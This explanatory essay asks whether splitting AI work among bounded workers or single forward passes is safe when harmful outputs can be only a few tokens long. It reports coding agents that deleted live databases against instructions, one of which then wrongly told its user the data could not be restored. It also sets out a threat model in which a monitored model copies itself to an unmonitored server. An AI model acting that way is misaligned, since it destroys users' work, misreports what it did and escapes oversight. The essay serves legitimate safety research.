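# Short harmful outputs and the search needed to find them

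## Bounded workers and why one small step is thought to be safe

Some proposals for safe AI divide a large task among many bounded workers. Each worker gets a small piece of the task, limited time or computation, and no memory of the other pieces. A worker may be a person or a single call to a language model, an AI system that reads and writes text in tokens, units of about a word or part of a word. Proponents hope that a dangerous plan takes more thinking than any one worker can do, so that the whole system could do a great deal of useful work without any single worker being clever enough to do great harm.

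The main reason to doubt this hope is that a harmful action can be very short. An exploit, the input that abuses a flaw in a piece of software, may be one line long. Finding that line may have taken months, but a bounded worker has the few seconds needed to type it. Limiting how much a worker may write therefore gives little protection. If the small pieces are safe, it is because no worker could come up with such a line.

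### A question split into parts

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) uses the example of choosing between two designs for a public transit system. The person in charge asks other workers which design is more useful, which costs more, and what could go wrong with each. The worker who gets the cost question splits it into construction, maintenance, and non-financial drawbacks such as disruption during the building work. The worker who gets maintenance asks others to look for comparable projects. Further down, a worker might be asked how much it costs to maintain one existing tram line each year, and can answer in a few minutes without knowing that anyone is planning a transit system. The answers then go back up this tree of workers, with each worker combining the answers from below, until the person in charge weighs the results.

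A tree of delegated tasks grows quickly. *Factored Cognition*, a project description from the non-profit research group Ought, includes a thought experiment in which you have 15 minutes to answer a question and may hand up to 100 tasks to copies of yourself. Each copy also has 15 minutes, but runs so fast that you see its answer at once. If the copies can delegate in the same way, the second level has 10,000 workers and the third has a million. The third level alone does 250,000 hours of work, or about 125 years of full-time work, although no worker spends more than 15 minutes.

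Ought asks what a tree like this could achieve, and the question remains open. Sums and look-ups are easy to split up. It is harder to split up problems that people solve by slowly learning a subject, such as an exercise from the middle of a mathematics textbook, because no worker stays long enough to learn the first half of the book.

### Iterated amplification and meta-execution

The idea of building AI this way comes largely from Paul Christiano, who was at OpenAI when he and his co-authors published the transit example. Their method, iterated amplification, addresses a problem in training. Someone has to supply good answers or score the model's own, but no single person can do either reliably for a task such as setting economic policy.

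To answer a question, the person asks the model a fixed number of subquestions, one at a time, reading each answer before continuing, and then writes a final answer. The model learns to predict that final answer directly from the question, and the improved model becomes the assistant in the next round. At first the model answers at random, so the person does all the work and the model learns to answer only questions a person can answer alone. Once it can do that, the person can use it to answer slightly harder questions, which the model then learns to answer. Christiano and colleagues write that, if all goes well, the model ends up approximating an exponentially large team of copies of the person.

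They tried this on five artificial tasks. One gives the model a fixed shuffle of up to 64 items and asks where an item ends up after many repetitions. The question "where is it after 12 shuffles?" becomes "where is it after 6?", asked twice in a row, and so on down to single shuffles, which can be looked up directly. The model learned all five tasks almost as fast as when it was trained on the correct answers. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 demonstrations of how to split a question, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of solved examples. But a hand-written program did the splitting, and they acknowledge that the results leave open whether people can split messy real questions at all.

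The tree exists only during training. The finished model answers in one go and may use shortcuts that look nothing like the splitting it learned from. A worker in a late round can therefore do alone what took a whole team in an earlier one. This matters for safety because "one small step" gets larger from round to round.

Meta-execution is Christiano's stricter version of the tree, in which no worker needs to see the whole question. Everything in it is a message, which is a piece of text with pointers to other messages. A worker sees the text of the message it receives and can open a pointer, start a new worker, send a worker a message, or reply and stop. The designer can also set a budget for the whole tree, such as a billion operations. A worker that delegates must hand over part of its share, and one that runs out must reply immediately.

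Christiano wanted to protect the workers from what they read. A clever argument might persuade a worker to sabotage the group, and it would then persuade ten copies of that worker too. If each copy sees only a fragment, the whole argument may never reach any of them. He called the general aim security amplification, which means building a group that is harder to attack than any of its members. In the strictest version, a worker may see only very simple inputs, where "simple" means probable under a certain way of generating questions. Christiano felt fairly safe with a hundred million of these inputs, which is the number of two-word phrases that can be made from a vocabulary of 10,000 words. He later wrote that meta-execution cannot achieve security amplification on its own, though he still found the basic approach plausible.

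This work is mostly about the inputs to a worker, and limiting those doesn't rule out a short harmful output. If a worker has only a hundred million possible inputs, an engineer could in principle replace it with a table that lists its answer to each. One of those answers could still be an exploit, even though looking it up takes no thinking.

### One run of a language model as a worker

Today's nearest equivalent of the person with 15 minutes is the forward pass, a single run of a language model's network that produces one token. Nearly all current models are transformers, which pass information through a fixed sequence of layers, so the number of sequential steps in one pass is also fixed. To reason for longer, the model has to write text and read it back. This text is called its chain of thought.

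Researchers have begun to quantify this limit. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, define it as the length of the longest computation a model can do without readable intermediate steps, and they calculate upper bounds for Google's Gemma 3 models. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (2026), from the safety group Redwood Research, applies a related measure to many models with public weights. That measure mostly tracks the number of layers and has grown slowly in recent years. Growth would probably stay slow if developers kept scaling up standard transformers, but it could speed up if they switched to designs that reason in internal states instead of text.

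Experiments can measure how much thinking fits inside the limit. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* tests models without a chain of thought ("no-CoT") and measures how long a person needs for questions that a model gets right half the time. In June 2026, that time was about three minutes for leading models such as GPT-5.5. It doubles roughly once a year, about half as fast as on software tasks where models may write out their reasoning. Redwood Research attributes the gap to the fact that most gains since GPT-4 have come from written reasoning, not from more reasoning in a single pass. The worker is therefore fairly weak, and it is improving more slowly than the system around it.

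The comparison with Christiano's workers is loose in two ways. A forward pass can draw on all the text so far, while a worker in meta-execution sees only a small piece of text. And limiting the number of sequential steps does not limit what the network has memorised or how much it computes in parallel within each step. Even so, some safety plans now depend on the forward pass being harmless. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) lists the claim that a model could not cause a catastrophe within single forward passes among those that researchers have yet to establish.

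### Three premises and a conclusion

The reasoning behind all these schemes can be put like this:

1. A catastrophe requires an action that is hard to find.
2. Finding it takes more search than one worker can do.
3. Workers do not carry out the search jointly without showing it.
4. So no single step produces the action.

The fourth line is the conclusion, and the other three are its premises. The argument is attractive because it does not assume good intentions. Christiano's own case for the tree relies on workers making an honest effort, and on combining them in a way that adds no harmful optimisation. The numbered argument would hold even for a worker who wanted to do damage, because 15 minutes would not be enough to work out how.

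The first premise is a claim about the world. Many people have tried to break the systems that societies depend on, so any way to break them badly is presumably hard to find. The second premise is that finding such an action requires more search than a worker can do. The safety researcher Fabien Roger has defended this premise for forward passes, arguing that an effective plan to defeat humanity takes more serial steps than a model has layers.

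The third premise is the awkward one, because a tree of workers is only worth building if it can find things that a single worker cannot. The tree's defenders therefore can't argue that it is bad at searching. They have to argue that a big search leaves behind questions and half-finished results that somebody can read and understand.

### The objection from short outputs

If the harmful action is only a few tokens long, every worker has room to write it. The small size of the step, which seemed to provide the protection, then does not directly prevent the action. Safety depends entirely on the worker being unable to find the action, and a worker may arrive at it without searching from scratch.

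Suppose a safe has a six-digit code and each try takes ten seconds. Trying all million codes would take about 116 days without a break. A worker with 15 minutes gets 90 tries, and so has about a 1 in 11,000 chance of opening the safe. Premise 2 looks sound on these figures, but dialling the right code takes no longer than dialling a wrong one, and there are at least four ways a worker could come to dial it.

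A worker could enter the code by chance while typing digits for some other reason, which is one way premise 1 could fail. This matters if working codes are common, because then the action was never hard to find. If they are rare, it matters only if there are so many workers that unlikely accidents start to happen.

Recall undermines premise 2, which assumes that whoever produces the action must also do the search that finds it. With recall, someone else has already done the search. If an earlier visitor searched for the 116 days and left the code on a note, the worker only needs to have read the note.

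Trained skill is another reason to doubt premise 2. A safecracker who has practised on a thousand safes of the same make might need only three tries to open a new one, without being given its code, because practice has made the remaining search small enough to fit into 15 minutes. Limiting the worker's time doesn't limit their earlier practice. For a language model, that practice is training, which can use vastly more computation than any single forward pass.

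The last route is to divide the search among workers, which challenges premise 3. In Ought's tree, the 10,000 workers on the second level could each try 90 codes, covering 900,000 of the million, with nobody working longer than 15 minutes. A worker told to try the codes from 314,010 to 314,099 would probably notice something odd, as would anyone reading the instructions, so premise 3 holds in that version. It fails if each piece looks innocent on its own, or if nobody reads a tree that large. It could also fail without any plan to search, if selection among the workers' outputs happened to favour harmful ones.

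People who rely on models having to reason in writing have themselves pointed out a more direct problem with Premise 1. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) is a position paper by researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other organisations. They think many of the most severe risks probably do require difficult reasoning. They have in mind harms that take planning and concealment, such as sabotage, or a model copying itself out of its developer's control. But they leave open whether the most serious harms need such reasoning in general. They accept that some dangerous actions will take no reasoning to carry out, and they expect this to matter more as people routinely trust AI systems with high-stakes tasks.

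## When a few tokens are enough to cause a catastrophe

The objection from short outputs depends on a few tokens being able to cause a catastrophe. They can do harm only if a machine or an organisation acts on them, and somebody must have built the machine or set up the organisation beforehand.

In July 2025, for example, an AI coding agent deleted a live database with the 15-character command `npm run db:push`. The German technology site Heise, in *Artificial intelligence*, took the wording from screenshots the user had posted. The command can be this short because the agent only has to name a script. npm, a standard tool for JavaScript projects, looks up "db:push" in the project's list of scripts and runs that script, which starts other programs that change the database.

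The length of a harmful action therefore depends on the interface, meaning the commands a system accepts and what each one does. An engineer can make almost any action one word long by writing a program for it and giving the program a one-word name. Permissions matter just as much, because a stranger with no access to the project could type the same 15 characters on their own computer without harming the database.

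This makes it hard to say how dangerous a bounded worker is without knowing where its output goes. A worker in Christiano's tree can affect very little, because its answer goes only to the worker that asked. A coding agent can run commands on live systems, so the same forward pass can do far more harm there without being any more capable.

A short output could lead to a catastrophe as a trigger, a component, or a recipe. A trigger causes the harm as soon as a system acts on it. A component makes the harm possible, but many other actions must follow. A recipe is a short idea that other people have to carry out.

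### A trigger: the nuclear launch order

An American nuclear launch order is shorter than a tweet, according to the Arms Control Association's *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority*. The order names the war plan and the time to begin the strike, and includes an unlock code that the firing crews need. Global Zero (2020), which campaigns to eliminate nuclear weapons, puts the length at half a tweet. Half a tweet was then at most 140 characters, or some tens of tokens.

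Global Zero also describes how the order would be sent during an incoming missile attack. About 17 minutes in, the president tells the Pentagon's war room which response to execute, and the war room asks for a code to confirm the president's identity. By minute 20, the war room has sent the order directly to the submarines, bombers and missile crews.

Those 140 characters rely on weapons, crews and a very large communications network. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) cites an estimate that the network has 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space. The order also relies on rules of command. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) explains that only the president can authorise the use of nuclear weapons, and that military advisers may give advice but must then pass on and implement the order. According to the Council on Foreign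 Relations' *Who Can Start a Nuclear War?*, the United States has kept its weapons ready to launch within minutes since the Cold War. A long order would slow the launch.

At least one catastrophic action, the order to launch missiles, is only a few tokens long. A president does not have to search for it, because staff present the options and the president picks one. Other people cannot launch missiles because they lack the authority and the codes, and a year to think would not change that. With a trigger like this, the difficulty of finding the action may offer no protection, so safety depends on who has permission to take it.

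A worker with launch authority would be dangerous even with only a second to answer. This is probably the easiest way to understand Korbak and colleagues' concern about high-stakes tasks, since each such task may give a model another opportunity to cause a catastrophe with a few tokens.

### A component: the exploit

An exploit usually gets an attacker into one computer or one account. The attacker must still find out what is there, move on to other machines, and steal or destroy something. Defenders may notice the attack at any point. Even an exploit that the attack can't do without may do little damage if nobody follows it up.

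A launch order works because engineers designed a system to respond to it, whereas an exploit relies on a programming mistake that makes software react to some unusual input in a way its developers never intended. No manual lists that input, so somebody usually has to search for it.

Limiting permissions may also not be enough, because exploits often give the attacker permissions that nobody granted. If a developer connects a worker to a single harmless program, the restriction holds only as long as that program has no flaw the worker can use to get out.

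Whether a short output can trigger a catastrophe or is only one component of it depends on the target. Someone who uses a flaw to take control of an ordinary office computer still has a lot of work to do before they can cause a catastrophe, but if the same kind of flaw is in the software that opens a dam's floodgates, they might need only one more command.

### A recipe: "easy nukes"

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom asks what would have happened if making a nuclear bomb had taken only a battery, a piece of metal and two sheets of glass in the right arrangement. In reality, the physicist Leo Szilard was annoyed to read in September 1933 that Ernest Rutherford had dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from nuclear reactions as "moonshine". He went for a walk and thought of the nuclear chain reaction. A bomb based on it turned out to need kilograms of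 plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and making either one takes a great deal of money and effort.

That recipe could fit in one sentence, and Szilard would have had great trouble keeping it secret. He could not persuade other physicists to stop publishing without telling them why, and telling them would spread the secret. If the American government banned nuclear physics, some of the students it had thrown out would guess the reason. Scientists in other countries would find the method themselves.

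After bombs destroyed a few cities, governments might try to confiscate glass and batteries, using informants, police raids and on-the-spot executions. Bostrom calls this the optimistic scenario. In his pessimistic scenario, law and order collapse and factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons.

A recipe does harm only if someone follows it, and Bostrom thinks enough people would. He uses the term "apocalyptic residual" for those who would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves, and adds extortionists and people who just want to see what would happen. Following the recipe takes only ordinary materials and a small number of willing people, and the world already has both. Nobody could prevent it by withholding a launch code, because people don't need permission to use a battery. A worker with no access to anything could therefore cause a catastrophe by answering a physics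 question, provided the answer got out.

Length is relative here too, but to what the reader already knows rather than to a machine. The recipe fits in a sentence only because the reader knows what a battery is and where to buy one. How many people must be able to follow a recipe before it threatens civilisation depends on how much damage each use does. Bostrom points out that a more destructive method can be harder to carry out and still pose that threat.

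None of this is evidence that such a recipe exists. Bostrom treats that as an open question, although he thinks it would be unreasonable to feel confident that there is no such technology left to discover. The real history of the bomb counts somewhat against short recipes. Szilard's idea was short and came to him on a walk, but turning it into a weapon took the Manhattan Project. More than seventy years after Hiroshima, only nine states had nuclear weapons, and no private group is believed ever to have had one. But nobody could have known in 1933 that the bomb would be so hard to build, because that depended on facts about physics that people had yet to discover.

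### Accidents with short commands

In several accidents, a short command did a great deal of damage, although nobody was looking for a way to do harm.

Amazon's storage service, S3, holds data for many other companies. On the morning of 28 February 2017, an employee trying to fix a slow billing system ran a routine command to take a few servers out of service. According to Amazon Web Services' *Summary of the Amazon S3 Service Disruption* (2017), one input was incorrect, and the command removed too many servers. Some of them supported the index, which records the location of every item stored in the region. Without it, customers could not read, list, save or delete anything.

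Amazon had not completely restarted the index in its larger regions for many years, and doing so took longer than expected. The service was back to normal 4 hours and 17 minutes after the command. *Here's Why Amazon's Cloud Suffered a Meltdown This Week* (King, 2017) lists the workplace tools Slack and Trello among the products affected. For the first two hours, Amazon could not update the status of individual services on its public status page, because the page's controls relied on S3.

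The 15-character command from July 2025 had a smaller effect, but a language model issued it. Jason Lemkin, a technology entrepreneur, was building an app with Replit's coding agent and had told it to change nothing without his permission. The agent ran the command anyway and wiped records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, as Fortune (2025) reported. It then told Lemkin, wrongly, that he could not restore the data.

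He restored it, and the app was only a demonstration, but he estimated that he lost about 100 hours of work. Heise reported that Replit was using the same database for testing and for the live app at the time. A command run during development could therefore destroy live data.

A similar accident happened in April 2026 at PocketOS, which makes software that car rental companies use for reservations and customer records. Its coding agent, Cursor, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's live database and backups in nine seconds with a single request to Railway, the firm that hosted them. According to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, some rental companies could not find records for customers who were arriving to pick up their cars. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Claude-Powered AI Agent Deletes Production Database in 9 Seconds* reports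 that the disruption lasted more than 30 hours.

*Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Mahmoud Abdelwahab's post on Railway's blog, reproduces the request. It is three lines long, perhaps a hundred tokens, and most of it is an address, a password-like access token and an identification number. The single word `volumeDelete` does the damage. Nobody had asked for a deletion. In Abdelwahab's account, the agent treated it as a reasonable step towards fixing an unrelated problem.

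This accident involved a little search, because the agent first had to find the access token in a file on the user's machine. That token gave access to everything in the account, although Railway also offers tokens that cover only one project. But the agent did not have to search for a harmful command, because deleting a volume is an ordinary function of Railway's service.

These accidents did serious harm, but they were not catastrophes. Amazon restored its service the same day, and Lemkin got his data back. PocketOS did too, Tom's Hardware reported, after early accounts had described the loss as permanent. Bostrom counts an event as devastating to civilisation if it kills at least 15 per cent of the world's people or cuts global economic output by more than half for over a decade, and the three accidents are nowhere near that. They are good evidence that a worker can do a lot of damage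 with a short output and hardly any thought, but weak evidence about catastrophes, because the operators had backups or could restart their machines, whereas the destruction of a city can't be undone.

All three companies responded by changing the interface. Amazon's tool now removes servers more slowly and will not take a system below its minimum capacity. Replit began separating test databases from live ones. Railway used to give customers 48 hours to undo a deletion made on its website, but a deletion requested directly by a program took effect at once. It now applies the delay to both, without having made any AI model less capable, so the customer could cancel the deletion if the hundred tokens that took PocketOS offline were sent today.

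### Whether one action would be enough

Defenders of the second premise can reasonably reply that an AI system would have to coordinate many actions to take control of the world, such as hacking millions of devices at once to make critical infrastructure fail, and manipulating people in key positions. No group of humans has ever gained control of humanity's future. If a takeover needs a long sequence of actions, no single short output is enough, and a worker is very unlikely to find the whole sequence by chance.

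This seems right about takeover, and most of the examples fit it. An exploit needs a follow-up, and the worst of the three accidents was over within days. But it does not cover every catastrophe. A nuclear war could kill huge numbers of people without leaving anyone in charge, and the people in Bostrom's story who set off home-made bombs do not plan to rule.

Even if a takeover requires a long plan, its first step may remove the barrier to all the others. Suppose a developer runs a model only as a bounded worker, with a small budget and with people reading its messages. A single command copies the model to an outside server, where it has no budget limit and nobody reads its messages. The bounded worker only has to find that command. The copy can work out the rest of the plan, which may still be long and difficult, with as much time and written reasoning as its computing resources allow.

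The danger depends on what happens after the first step. If a worker removes the barrier by accident, probably nothing follows unless a person or system is ready to take advantage of it. The copy in the example would still need a reason to carry on, and somebody might notice the missing budget or the unfamiliar server. The danger also depends on how much a single step can give access to. With the token that PocketOS's agent found, one request could reach everything in the account. With a token for a single unrelated project, the agent would have needed another way to reach the live database.

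## Output length, search cost and improbability

A coding agent took moments to write the request that wiped PocketOS's database, while an exploit of the same length might take a team of specialists months to find. Counting tokens therefore isn't enough to tell whether a bounded worker could produce a harmful action. That also depends on how much work it takes to find the action and how likely the particular worker is to write it.

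### Three quantities

Output length is the easiest of the three to calculate. A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question, and picking one token from a vocabulary of 100,000 takes log2(100,000), or about 16.6 bits. Twenty tokens take about 332 bits, and there are 10^100 different sequences of that length.

Search cost is the computation, time or money someone spends to find a working action, including on failed attempts. It depends on what they are looking for and what tools they have.

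Surprisal measures how improbable an output is for a given worker. It is the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability that the worker produces that output. An output with a probability of one half has a surprisal of 1 bit, and each further halving of the probability adds another bit. A worker needs, on average, about 2^s attempts to produce an output with a surprisal of s bits.

If exactly one 20-token string exploits a certain flaw, and that string is 332 bits long, picking every token uniformly at random would take about 10^100 attempts to produce it, which is infeasible on any computer. A language model that gives each correct token a probability of one half, given the earlier ones, would write the exploit about once in a million samples, because the surprisal is only 20 bits. At a probability of 0.9 per token, it would take about eight samples, even though the exploit is the same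 length.

If several strings would work, their probabilities add up. A thousand equally likely exploits would be about 10 bits easier to hit than one.

The three quantities can differ widely, as these cases show:

| Output | Length | Search cost | Surprisal |
|---|---|---|---|
| A six-digit safe code, dialled by a stranger | 20 bits | Up to 116 days of dialling | 20 bits |
| The same code, dialled by someone who has read it on a note | 20 bits | A glance at the note | Close to 0 |
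| Twenty tokens from a worker asked for random ones | 332 bits | None, since any tokens will do | 332 bits |
| The smaller prime factor of 62,615,533, guessed by a person | 13 bits | Under a second on a laptop | About 10 bits |

A worker asked for random tokens effortlessly writes something extremely improbable every time. Surprisal indicates difficulty only when someone has decided beforehand which outputs count as a success.

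In the prime factor example, the smaller factor could be any of 999 primes. A laptop can try them all with little computation, but a person who has to answer at once can't, and will usually guess wrong.

Anyone who can run the worker repeatedly and check its outputs can expect to find an output with a surprisal of s bits after about 2^s samples and as many checks. For them, surprisal sets an upper limit on the expected search, and a better method may succeed much sooner.

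### Why the difficulty is not in the string

Theorists have developed finer measures of a string than its length. One might hope that such a measure would show how much work it took to find an exploit.

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints it. A string of a million zeros has very low complexity, because a short program can print it by repeating one instruction. Most strings have no program much shorter than themselves. There are fewer than 2^(n−10) programs shorter than n−10 bits, so fewer than one in a thousand n-bit strings can be printed by a program more than 10 bits shorter than the string.

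Changing the programming language changes K(x) by at most a fixed amount, because a program in one language can begin with an interpreter for another, and the interpreter's length doesn't depend on x. This amount hardly matters for a large file. But for a 332-bit exploit, the interpreter may be longer than the exploit, and someone could even design a language in which a one-bit program outputs the exploit, so we can learn very little about it from K(x).

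Kolmogorov complexity also ignores how long the program runs. Charles Bennett's logical depth takes this into account. The depth of x at significance level s is the running time of the fastest program that prints x and is at most s bits longer than the shortest program that does.

A million zeros are shallow because a short program can print them quickly. A random string is also shallow, because its shortest program does little more than copy it out. A large table of solved chess endgames is deep, because a short program can compute it from the rules of chess only by running for a long time, and any fast program must contain much of the table.

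Depth can fail to reflect the long search behind a short string, because a program that simply copies out the string is also short. For a 20-token exploit x, the program "print x" has 332 bits plus a small constant. Once s is large enough to allow that program, the depth of x falls to the few hundred steps it takes to print it.

Leonid Levin combined the two costs in a single number. His measure Kt(x) is the smallest value of

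|p| + log2(t)

over all programs p that print x within t steps, where |p| is the program's length in bits. Doubling the running time costs as much as adding one bit to the program. The reason for this exchange rate is that someone could run all programs side by side and halve a program's share of the time for every extra bit of length. A program of length |p| that needs t steps would then finish after about 2^|p| × t steps in total, and the logarithm of that is |p| + log2(t).

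Now take any string x. The program "print x" is about |x| bits long and runs for about |x| steps, so

Kt(x) ≤ |x| + log2|x| + c

where c is a constant that depends on the programming language. For 20 tokens this comes to about 340 bits plus c. For a six-digit code it comes to about 24 bits plus c. The limit is the same for an exploit that took months to find and for 20 tokens of nonsense. Any short string is cheap to print once somebody has it.

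The difficulty arises only when someone has a target and must find a string that works on it. Suppose a program receives the target software as input and must output an exploit, x. The exploit is hard to find when no such program is both short and fast. "Try every string until one works" is short but may run for longer than the age of the universe. "Print x" is fast, but whoever writes it must already know x.

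### The brute-force bound

In a search problem, the searcher has to find a string that passes a test, which returns yes or no for each candidate. If the answer has n bits, there are 2^n candidates, so the search takes at most 2^n tests. If M candidates would pass, a searcher who tries them in random order needs about 2^n / M tests on average.

At a million tests per second, trying every candidate takes:

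| Length of the answer | Time |
|---|---|
| 20 bits | 1 second |
| 40 bits | 13 days |
| 60 bits | 37,000 years |
| 80 bits | 38 billion years |
| 332 bits (20 tokens) | 3 × 10^86 years |

These are upper limits for someone who starts from scratch. Martin Hellman showed in 1980 that work done in advance can make later searches much faster. Even without that work, a searcher who understands the target can usually do better than trying every possibility.

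Nobody knows how much better a searcher can do in general, and a widely used conjecture about this turned out to be false in October 2026. It concerned a problem called 3-SAT. The searcher gets a list of conditions, each involving three yes-or-no variables, and must set n variables so that every condition holds. The exponential time hypothesis was that any method must take at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case, for some fixed c above zero. OpenAI proved that a faster method exists, as the computer scientist Lance Fortnow explained on a blog he shares with Bill Gasarch, in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Apart from constants and smaller factors, the new method takes

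2^(n log log n / √(log n))

steps. The exponent grows slightly more slowly than n, which is enough to refute the hypothesis. Computational Complexity also mentions an observation by Bernardo Subercaseaux that a similar saving follows for any problem whose answers a computer can check in a given number of steps.

The saving is small at realistic sizes. With logarithms in base 2 and the hidden constant set to one, a problem with a million variables would have an exponent of about 970,000. The exponent would fall to half the number of variables only at 2^256 variables, far more than any computer could store.

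The older methods matter more in practice. Many solvers for these problems use conflict-driven clause learning, which turns each dead end into a new condition to avoid similar ones later. Fortnow predicts in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that the new algorithm will never beat this method. Such solvers often handle real problems with huge numbers of variables quickly, although nobody can guarantee that they always will. The worst case is therefore a poor guide to how long a particular search will take, including a search for a flaw in a particular program.

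"Optiland" is Fortnow's name for a world where people get most of the benefits of fast search while encryption stays secure. He thinks the world is moving towards it, and that breaking codes is one of the few practical tasks still out of reach. If he is right, most of the searches that stay hard will be ones people designed to be hard.

### Short answers that are infeasible to find

Encryption depends on puzzles of this kind. A one-way function f is easy to compute but hard to reverse. "Hard to reverse" means that if someone picks a random n-bit input x and reveals only f(x), every efficient method of finding an input that gives f(x) succeeds with a probability that shrinks faster than 1/n, 1/n², or any other fixed power of 1/n as n grows.

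Multiplying two large primes is a standard candidate for a one-way function, meaning one that is easy to compute but hard to reverse. Anyone can work out by hand that 7,907 × 7,919 is 62,615,533, but finding those two factors by dividing by each prime in turn may take 999 divisions. Nobody has published a fast way to factor products with hundreds of digits on an ordinary computer, although a large enough quantum computer could do it.

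The answer can be very short. A typical 128-bit encryption key would fit in eight tokens. With one known message and its encrypted version, a computer can test a key almost instantly. But if guessing were the best method, a machine trying a billion billion keys a second would need about 11 trillion years to try them all. A bounded worker would have essentially no chance of guessing the key, even though it could type it in a second or two.

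This is the best case for the second premise behind bounded workers, since the answer is short and the search is infeasible. But nobody has proved that one-way functions exist. A proof would settle P versus NP, the question of whether every problem whose answers are quick to check is also quick to solve. If the answer is yes, one-way functions do not exist and much of today's encryption would be breakable, as MIT Technology Review's *The 50-year-old problem that eludes theoretical computer science* (2021) explains.

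Fortnow's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026) illustrates the question with the problem of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. A computer can check a list of 300 names by looking up only 44,850 pairs. Nobody knows a way to find a list that passes that is much faster than trying every group of 300.

That post is from 3 December 2026, when the question was still open, and Fortnow tells readers not to expect AI to settle it soon. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson disagrees. In November, Anthropic and OpenAI each proved that VP ≠ VNP. *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) describes this as an algebraic version of P ≠ NP that researchers have treated as a warm-up since the late 1970s. A day later, in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, Aaronson (2026) wrote that he felt for the first time that a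 proof of P ≠ NP was not far away.

Even a proof that P ≠ NP would not be enough for encryption, because it would mean only that every method fails or takes too long on some cases, which might be rare. Encryption needs puzzles that are hard almost every time and that somebody can create together with their answers.

The assumptions about particular puzzles are even less certain. Aaronson expected some of the new algorithms to break encryption already in use. Days later, Anthropic released a quantum algorithm for some of the mathematical problems behind two new encryption standards. The blogger thezvi reports in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* that it beats earlier methods only for keys much larger than anyone uses. But the US National Security Agency and a group of large companies urged everyone to replace older encryption because of other results that OpenAI and Anthropic had not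 published.

A one-way function also can't protect an answer that is easy to guess. On 29 November 2026, Charles Hoskinson, who said he had been briefed on Anthropic's paper, posted its title as an unsalted hash. A hash function turns text into a string of characters that should be infeasible to reverse. "Unsalted" means that no random characters were mixed in, so people could hash guessed titles and check for a match. thezvi notes that somebody had recovered the title by 7:10 the next morning.

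The function need not have been flawed. A plausible title for a cryptography paper has far lower surprisal than a random string of the same length, and anyone could test a guess exactly against the posted hash.

Most harmful actions are more like that title than like a 128-bit encryption key, which is deliberately chosen at random from 2^128 possibilities. Software flaws aren't chosen this way, and an exploit usually consists of ordinary commands in an unusual arrangement. For a worker that knows the subject, the exploit's surprisal may be far below its length in bits.

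### What a test is worth

The hash example shows how much a good test helps a searcher. Without one, a worker that writes the right answer once in a million samples is of little use to an attacker, who cannot tell which of the million answers is right.

Tests also differ in how much they reveal. Take the six-digit safe again, where each try lasts ten seconds. If the safe only opens or stays shut, a stranger needs up to a million tries. If the dial clicks whenever one more digit is right, the stranger can work out the digits one by one, with at most ten tries for each. The code is just as long, but finding it takes at most 60 tries, or ten minutes, so a worker with 15 minutes could open the safe alone. If the safe locks for good after three wrong codes, the stranger has a 3 in a million chance, however much time they have.

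Exploits are among the easiest harmful actions to test. An attacker can install the same software on their own machine, try an input, and restart the program if it crashes. A failed attempt takes little time or money, and the victim never learns of it. The attacker can also run thousands of copies at once, and a crash often shows which part of the program to look at next.

The search for a plan that would cause a catastrophe has to run on a model of the world, such as a simulation, a theory, or the planner's own judgement. Someone who wants to know whether a plan would cut off a country's food supply can't run repeated trials on a real country. A real attempt that fails may alert the defenders, who then change the system the attacker was studying.

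More searching doesn't correct a model's mistakes. Suppose one plan in a million would work. The model accepts that plan, but it also accepts one in a thousand of the plans that would fail. Searching a million plans then yields about a thousand accepted ones, only one of which works. The model has improved the odds from one in a million to about one in a thousand, a gain of about 10 bits. Searching a billion plans would produce a longer list with the same proportion of failures. To do better, the planner needs a more accurate model, or a second one that makes different mistakes.

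This is probably the best reason to expect a catastrophic action to be harder to find than an exploit, but it has limits. A launch order needs no test, because the people who built the system know what the order does. An attacker can also test the parts of a plan separately, even if nobody can test the whole.

A model can also be good enough to replace a full test. The Manhattan Project scientists never set off a bomb of the Hiroshima design before the attack, because they trusted their calculations. The bomb they had exploded in the New Mexico desert three weeks earlier used plutonium, whereas the Hiroshima bomb used uranium and a different mechanism.

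### Christiano's measure

Christiano used a version of surprisal in his work on security amplification, to define which questions are "simple" enough for a worker to see. He imagined picking a question at random, using any strategy that isn't actively malicious. For example, he might think of an event in his life and ask something about it. If µ(Q) is the probability that this process produces the question Q, its complexity is

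k(Q) = −log µ(Q)

With logarithms in base 2, it takes about 2^k draws from µ to get the question Q once. An attacker who ensures that a worker receives Q has therefore applied k bits of selection. The hundred million simple inputs that Christiano felt fairly safe with correspond to about 27 bits.

Christiano hoped to use an imagined process to show that splitting a question makes it simpler. Half the time, the process picks a question and then moves to one of the subquestions that come up in answering it. It might reach "When did this event happen?" from "Did it help cause the Great Depression?" or from "Was it a consequence of the Spanish flu?", so it can reach that subquestion in more ways than it can reach either of the other two questions.

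If each question leads to N subquestions, the probability of a subquestion is at least the combined probability of all the questions that lead to it, divided by 2N. If the original question accounts for no more than 1/(2N) of that combined probability, the subquestion is at least as probable as the original, and so no more complex. With 16 subquestions, the limit is 1/32, and to meet it each subquestion has to leave out about 5 bits of information about which question it came from.

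Christiano defined k for inputs because he was worried about attacks on workers. He was sure this was not the right definition and expected that somebody could find a better one. He suspected that a better definition would need a way of splitting questions in which even a small set of subquestions leads back to many different questions.

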